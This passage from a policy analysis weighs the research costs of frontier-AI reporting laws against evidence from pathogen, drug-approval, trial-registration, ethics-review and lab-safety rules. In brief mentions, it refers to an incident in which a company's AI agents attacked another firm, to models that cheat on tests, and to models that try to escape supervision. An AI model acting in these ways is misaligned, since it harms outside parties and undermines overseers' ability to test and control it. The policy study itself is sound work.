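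The laws may have contributed to these pauses, though the companies might equally have paused if no AI law existed. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, the European Commission had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and members of Congress were asking questions. A company's leaders might pause after an incident because they fear another one, because their lawyers fear a penalty, or for both reasons. Outsiders cannot tell which without records of the decision.

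Pauses also complicate the comparison because safety duties might prevent some of them. A very large developer at the bill's minimum spends about $3.3 billion a year, or $128 million every two weeks. If an incident stopped a third of its work for two weeks, the lost time would be worth about $43 million, nearly as much as three years of the compliance budget. Duties that prevented one such pause every three years would roughly pay for themselves. It is unknown whether reports and audits prevent incidents, and OpenAI's incident happened in a year when disclosure duties were already in force.

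### How disclosure could help research

Kierans and colleagues argue that documenting safety work can reduce the cost of developing AI. They cite research on nuclear operators in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a company manages risk can reduce its legal exposure and make insurance and financing easier to get. If such records lowered the interest rate on $1 billion of Marlow's borrowing by half a percentage point, the company would save $5 million a year, enough to pay for the audit in the budget. Lenders to AI companies may value the records less because they have far less experience of what an AI accident costs.

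Researchers also save time when other laboratories publish what went wrong. For example, the paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues on penalising a model's reasoning let other developers avoid the same mistake. But publishing it was voluntary, and the summary that SB 53 requires could omit such details. A legal duty to report helps research most if it covers methods and failures that companies would otherwise keep private.

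Some opponents of stricter rules accept part of this argument. Ball (2025) drafted a federal law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, in which Congress would find that transparency duties for the largest developers "foster insight and accelerate AI adoption". He gives no evidence for this finding, but he does try to avoid delay by giving a developer already covered by the law more time if it planned to release a model within 180 days of enactment. It would have 120 days after the release to publish its safety framework. If the median of seven weeks holds, another model would probably have overtaken it by then, so customers would have used the model during its most important months before the framework was published.

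A duty to publish could also make reports less informative, if lawyers become as cautious about them as about incident notices. Researchers could check this with fairly little effort by comparing how many system cards from before and after January 2026 state the number of attempts, the tools used and the results with safeguards off.

### Whether developers should slow down

So far this section has treated delay as a drawback, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that AI companies should increase their models' abilities more slowly. His essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and cooperating internationally. WLRN reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with his call for a slower pace.

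The case for slowing research is that safety methods are improving more slowly than the models. Extra months would let a company find out why its agents attacked another firm before it trains stronger ones. The extra time would help much less if the company spent it preparing a larger training run.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* studies a related choice with an economic model of one regulated laboratory that divides its computing among customers, safety research and research on new abilities. In the model, a regulator who also counts the risk of catastrophe would shift computing from research on new abilities to safety research without rationing customers further, so some slowing is intended. The results depend on how much people value the services and how productive safety research is, and some can reverse. Enforcement would also require a workable way to distinguish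 safety research from research on new abilities, and the two are often the same project. For instance, a better way to find a model's errors can also be used to train a stronger model.

President Trump rejected the call for regulation two days after Amodei's essay. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax. The leaders may want regulation because they think the danger is real, or, as critics suspect, because the rules would protect incumbents. The Chamber of Progress, an industry coalition, told MeriTalk that an early version of New York's RAISE Act would "crown the existing tech giants" while tying up small developers in red tape. That version would have forbidden some releases, which the amended law does not. But its heavier duties applied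 only to developers that had spent enough on computing, according to JD Supra, so few small companies would have faced them.

A better argument against slowing is that it postpones the benefits of AI and may let competitors who don't slow down catch up. Suppose a new generation of models would bring the public $100 billion a year in benefits. A 45-day delay would then cost about $12 billion. The delay would still be worthwhile if it gave developers time to lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by more than about 0.12 percentage points. Amodei and Trump would disagree about whether any delay could do that, because they disagree about how likely the disaster is. The delay might even raise the risk if a less careful competitor took the lead during those 45 days, which is why Amodei wants the industry and other countries to act together.

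The committee analysis that records the complaint about innovation also quotes the International AI Safety Report's point that acting early on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Incident reports and test records would supply some of that evidence without requiring any developer to stop work. But they would be a poor way to slow the industry down, because twenty people writing reports take the same time whether the model is harmless or dangerous, while a pause can be limited to the training run that worries people.

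## What similar duties did to research in other fields

The AI reporting laws are too new, and cover too few companies, for anyone to measure a small effect on research. Scientists and companies in other fields have worked under comparable duties for decades, and several studies have tried to measure how those duties affected research. The best of these studies compare people affected by a rule with similar people who weren't, because research output also changes for other reasons.

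### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria. No US law barred him from having them, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. From 1997, laboratories that shipped or received the most dangerous pathogens had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held anthrax, but the list was probably incomplete because laboratories that had not shipped or received any since 1997 did not have to register (Morse, *Pathogen Security*, 2015). Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the duty to anyone holding these pathogens, and added inspections and a security check on each person with access.

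*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after these laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium the rules did not cover, as a control. Morse gives the study's figures for papers published per million dollars of research funding.

| Organism | Covered by the laws | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
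|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

If the trend behind the *Klebsiella* figures also affected anthrax and Ebola research, the cost per paper rose a further 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. The laws could explain these further increases, but so could anything else that changed only for these two pathogens.

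Funding was the biggest such change. Suppose anthrax researchers published 170 papers a year on $10 million, and Congress then gave them $80 million. If they published 240 papers the next year, their papers per million dollars would fall from 17 to 3 even though they were publishing more. New money also pays for buildings and for weaker projects that nobody would have funded before. Morse adds that the study did not consider the kind of research being done, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the growing share of salaries that universities charge to grants. He works at the CDC, which helps run the programme, but these are fair objections.

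Dias and colleagues found that the field grew after 2002, with more papers, more authors and more collaboration between organisations. However, new authors left sooner, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Joint papers by American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola, but less common for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The rules on possession should have mattered least for that research, so they are unlikely to fully explain the decline.

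Interviews give better evidence that the rules caused delay. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, says that clearance to enter a high-security laboratory took about a month in 1998 and six to nine months by 2010. Elizabeth Casman, who co-wrote the study, told Grant that scientists had to record precise volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Morse cites surveys from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40% of researchers said they had paid for security upgrades out of research funds. According to Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents*, the government had expected the 2002 rules to cost each institution between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year.

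The benefits of these laws are hard to determine. Laboratories reported 88 losses and 639 accidental releases between 2004 and 2010, but no thefts. Investigators confirmed only one of the losses, a sample that a shipping company had destroyed. Nobody has comparable figures from before the laws, so the absence of thefts doesn't show that the laws prevented any.

The closest AI equivalent would be a licence to hold a frontier model's parameters, with a government check on every employee with access to them. No AI law in force goes that far. The existing laws also place their reporting duties on companies, whereas a pathogen researcher could be prosecuted personally, as Butler was.

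According to Morse, researchers in a 2006 study by the Stimson Center, a think tank, complained mainly about cost, time, paperwork and barriers to working with foreign colleagues. Some scientists also thought the rules too broad. For years the same controls applied to every listed organism, including the less dangerous ones. In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to set special security standards for the most dangerous, and a panel chose 13. The dispute returned in 2023, when an advisory board proposed wider review of pathogen experiments. *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined* warned that unnecessary review "would slow most microbiology research in the US". The same complaint would be much more justified against an AI law that covered everyone who fine-tunes an open model than against one that covered ten companies.

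### Drug approval

American drug law before 1962 resembled Gottheimer's AI bill. A company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to block it. Congress tightened the law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects in Europe. The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug worked, removed the time limit and let the agency regulate clinical tests.

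Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted the new chemical compounds that companies introduced as drugs before and after the 1962 drug amendments. The average fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate how many would have been introduced under the old law, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. Extended through the 1960s, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so Peltzman attributed the entire fall to the amendments.

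The timing gives some reason for doubt. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model accounts for that drop, but he fitted it to only 15 annual figures. The FDA and others argued that the industry had run short of promising research.

Peltzman answered by comparing the United States with Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. A worldwide shortage of ideas should have affected both countries. The comparison seems to understate the effect of regulation, because Britain began its own safety reviews in 1964, and American rules may have discouraged some drugs from British companies, which also sold in the United States. I find the comparison more convincing than the model.

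Losing 25 drugs a year would do little harm if most of them didn't work, so Peltzman used sales to test whether they did. If companies had been misleading doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs should have weakened as doctors gained experience with them, and the amendments should have removed that pattern. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing effective drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

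Sales are a weak test of whether a drug works, because many patients get better anyway and their doctors may credit the drug. When the FDA later reviewed about 3,400 products it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it judged roughly 30% of them ineffective. Peltzman also left drug safety out of this paper, although fear of another disaster like thalidomide had helped pass the law.

Another reply was that the amendments mainly eliminated minor drugs. Peltzman's figures on this are less clear than his conclusion. Before the amendments, important new drugs made up 1.58% of prescriptions a year after their launch. Afterwards they made up 0.57%, a fall of nearly two-thirds. But these figures exclude diuretics and oral contraceptives, two classes of drug that companies had invented shortly before 1960. With them included, the share fell by only a third, from 1.77% to 1.18%. Peltzman attributed the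 later sales of these two classes to research done before the amendments.

Recent evidence on approval rules is more mixed. The United States demands stronger proof than the European Union that coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, work. Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023), in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, cite a 2020 study by Matthew Grennan and Robert Town, which found that this proof was critical in reducing doubts about quality and helping doctors to adopt new stents. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that faster vaccine approval in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. It also finds that loosening the rules on entry for generic drugs discouraged innovation, but that the benefit to consumers from lower prices outweighed this loss.

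Only an AI permit system would closely resemble drug approval. A 5% to 10% tax on Marlow's annual sales of $6.7 billion would be $335 million to $670 million, at least 22 times the $15 million compliance budget in the earlier example. The 1962 amendments added a new burden of proof, removed a deadline and tightened control of testing, and Peltzman could not separate the effects of these changes. Legislators who want the proof without the delay could keep a deadline, as Gottheimer's bill does.

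### Trial registration

Researchers register a clinical trial by entering it in a public database and stating which result they will treat as the main one. Registration doesn't require anyone to judge the treatment. The US government opened its database, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published in 2000 or later (8%).

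A researcher who measures deaths, strokes, blood pressure and cholesterol has several chances to find a benefit. Unless he has named the main measure in advance, he can choose whichever one came out best. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the one they had registered. If the researchers had been free to call those results the main ones, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

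The study still can't prove that registration caused the change. Every later trial was in the database before publication and no earlier trial was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have had the same effect. Kaplan and Irvin note that ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a further benefit, and that the institute had become more involved in running trials. They ruled out a switch to tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. Their table shows that 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, so those researchers must have registered partway through, which is weaker protection than registering at the start.

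The drop in successful trials probably means that researchers were doing similar work and reporting it more honestly, not that medical research had collapsed. Similarly, if AI system cards contained fewer reassuring results after a reporting law took effect, the models might be no worse than before.

There is little sign that registration slowed clinical trials. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that the median length of completed trials fell from 4.3 years for those starting in 2000 to 1.6 years for those starting in 2015. The drop can't be credited to registration, because trials also became smaller and the figures leave out slow trials that are still running. But a heavy registration burden should have made trials longer.

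Compliance with trial registration improved slowly, which suggests that even a duty that requires little work needs enforcement. *Registration of published randomized trials* pooled 19 studies covering 5,144 trials and estimated that the registered share rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

The matching AI duty would be to register an important test before running it. In April, Marlow would file its 60 pathogen questions, the number of attempts and the score that would count as dangerous. If it then repeated its filter test 20 times and published only the one clean set, readers would notice. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it judges catastrophic risk, but not to register individual tests. The EU's Code comes closer, because signatories set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance.

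During the Second World War, the US patent office restricted disclosure instead of requiring it, ordering inventors to keep about 1 in 25 patent applications secret. Clancy's *How to Impede Technological Progress* describes research by Daniel Gross showing that the longer a patent stayed secret, the fewer later patents cited it. Companies that received more of these orders also patented less in the same fields after the war. This supports the idea that publishing results helps other researchers, although wartime inventions differ greatly from safety reports.

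### Ethics review and laboratory safety

University scientists who study people usually need approval from an ethics board before they begin. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) describe submitting one low-risk study to the boards of 43 clinics for US veterans. One board exempted it, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky.

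Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The research team spent about 4,680 hours on the process, or more than two years of one person's full-time work. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12% asked for a substantive change. Most of the rest wanted different wording in the consent form.

This is a single study, and it can't show what the boards prevented elsewhere. But it isolates the burden of duplicated review, because every board reviewed the same proposal. Since 2020, federal rules have required most American studies at several sites to use a single board. AI developers would face a similar problem if several states each required separate approval of the same model. The existing state laws mostly avoid this by requiring matching reports.

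Stricter safety rules that did not require prior approval seem to have hindered chemists much less. In December 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), suffered fatal burns when a chemical caught fire. The university system responded with more training, tighter protocols and more inspections. At UCLA, inspections rose from 1,100 in 2008 to 4,500 in 2012, according to Clancy.

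Galasso and colleagues followed 592 chemistry laboratories in the University of California system from 2004 to 2017. They compared laboratories that handle chemicals with those that do only theory or computing, which the new rules barely affected. After 2008, laboratories that handle chemicals published about 3% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison, a difference that could be due to chance. This is the most reliable comparison among the university studies because the two groups had followed similar trends before the accident.

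The rules changed what some chemists worked on. Clancy reports that among 42 laboratories with a long enough record, the eight heaviest users of dangerous compounds published about 1.2 fewer papers a year mentioning those compounds, though their total output did not fall significantly. Eight laboratories are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that counting papers or models could miss a change of topic. An AI reporting law could similarly shift research away from testing whether models try to escape supervision.

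Investigations of individual researchers seem to have done more damage. From 2018 the National Institutes of Health investigated American scientists over undisclosed links with China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* finds that scientists who had previously worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences afterwards. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study said that their research had suffered, and many had become reluctant to work with Chinese institutions. Political tension contributed to this along with the disclosure rules, but the episode is still a reason to place AI reporting duties on companies rather than individual researchers.

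### French firms near a size threshold

French companies take on extra labour duties when they reach 50 employees. A firm with 48 employees might therefore decide against developing a product that would require it to hire five more. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, found that a smaller share of firms just below the threshold innovated, and that these firms' innovation responded less when demand for their products grew.

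Aghion and colleagues used these patterns and an economic model to estimate that the rules reduced total innovation in France by 5.7%. In an earlier version, they estimated a 5.4% loss, attributed four-fifths of it to less innovation per firm, and found that it affected only small improvements, not radical inventions. The dip below 50 employees comes directly from the data, but the national figure depends on the model's assumptions about how firms would have behaved without the rules.

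The 5.7% estimate is for labour law and thousands of mostly small firms, so it can't be applied to AI. The incentive to stay just below a threshold does carry over, but only to developers near one. Marlow, with nearly $7 billion in annual revenue, is too far above California's $500 million threshold to consider shrinking.

### What carries over to frontier AI

| Case | Duty | Who bears it | Measured change | Closest AI duty |
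|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry laboratories | Record and follow safety procedures; accept inspections | Individual scientists and universities | About 3% fewer papers, possibly due to chance | Training and test records; compliance audits |
| Heart trials | Report the plan before the result | Individual scientists and their funders | Trials showing benefit fell from 57% to 8% | Registering a test in advance |
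| Dangerous pathogens | Seek approval; keep records; report losses | Individual scientists and their institutions | Cost per paper rose 2.3-fold to 5.7-fold | A licence to hold model parameters |
| Ethics review | Seek approval | Individual scientists | Median wait of 286 days in one study | Separate approvals from several authorities |
| New drugs | Seek approval | Mostly large firms | New drugs fell from 41.5 to 16.1 a year | A permit to release a model |
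| French labour law | Mixed duties, not specific to research | Firms with 50 or more employees | Innovation 5.7% lower, according to a model | Revenue and computation thresholds |

The largest losses in the table come from duties to seek approval, which supports treating reporting laws and permit systems separately. But the pathogen laws coincided with a surge in funding and the drug law with a scandal, so the size of the difference between the two kinds of duty is uncertain. None of these studies weighs the lost research against the disasters the rules may have prevented. A country could reasonably accept fewer anthrax papers in exchange for a lower risk of an anthrax attack.

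Each day of waiting would hurt an AI developer more than it hurts most scientists. A 286-day wait is longer than the 180-day release cycle in the earlier example. The lead on Epoch AI's index changes hands after a median of 49 days, so at that rate it would change about six times during the wait. A drug company can tolerate a wait partly because a patent keeps out copies for years after launch, whereas Marlow's rivals can release a better model within weeks. A report filed after release does not add this wait.

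Frontier AI is also far more concentrated. Clancy finds that policies that raise the cost of research mostly drive out marginal researchers and affect leaders least. When the US government restricted funding for stem cell research in 2001, work in the field dropped sharply, then largely recovered within three years as scientists found private money, state grants and foreign partners. The thresholds in the AI laws exempt most marginal developers. Marlow can hire people to do paperwork that a professor would have to do alone, but the start-up without revenue is more exposed.

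The concentration of frontier AI research in a few companies also has a drawback, however. Hundreds of chemistry laboratories might still study a dangerous compound after one gives it up, but if the lawyers at ten frontier companies all advise against the same safety experiment, perhaps nobody with access to the best models will do it.

The hardest difference to overcome is that safety measurement is less mature in AI. A drug reviewer can check whether patients in a controlled trial lived longer, and an inspector knows which chemicals catch fire in air, but AI developers can't yet agree on how to score a model that cheats. Approval helped doctors trust new stents because the trials could distinguish good stents from poor ones. Without equally good tests, an AI permit office could cause delays like those in drug approval while offering much weaker assurance, and its reviewers might disagree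 as widely as the 43 ethics boards did. Registering tests in advance would be easier to copy, because a developer can record its questions and the score it would consider dangerous even if there is no agreement on how much risk is acceptable.
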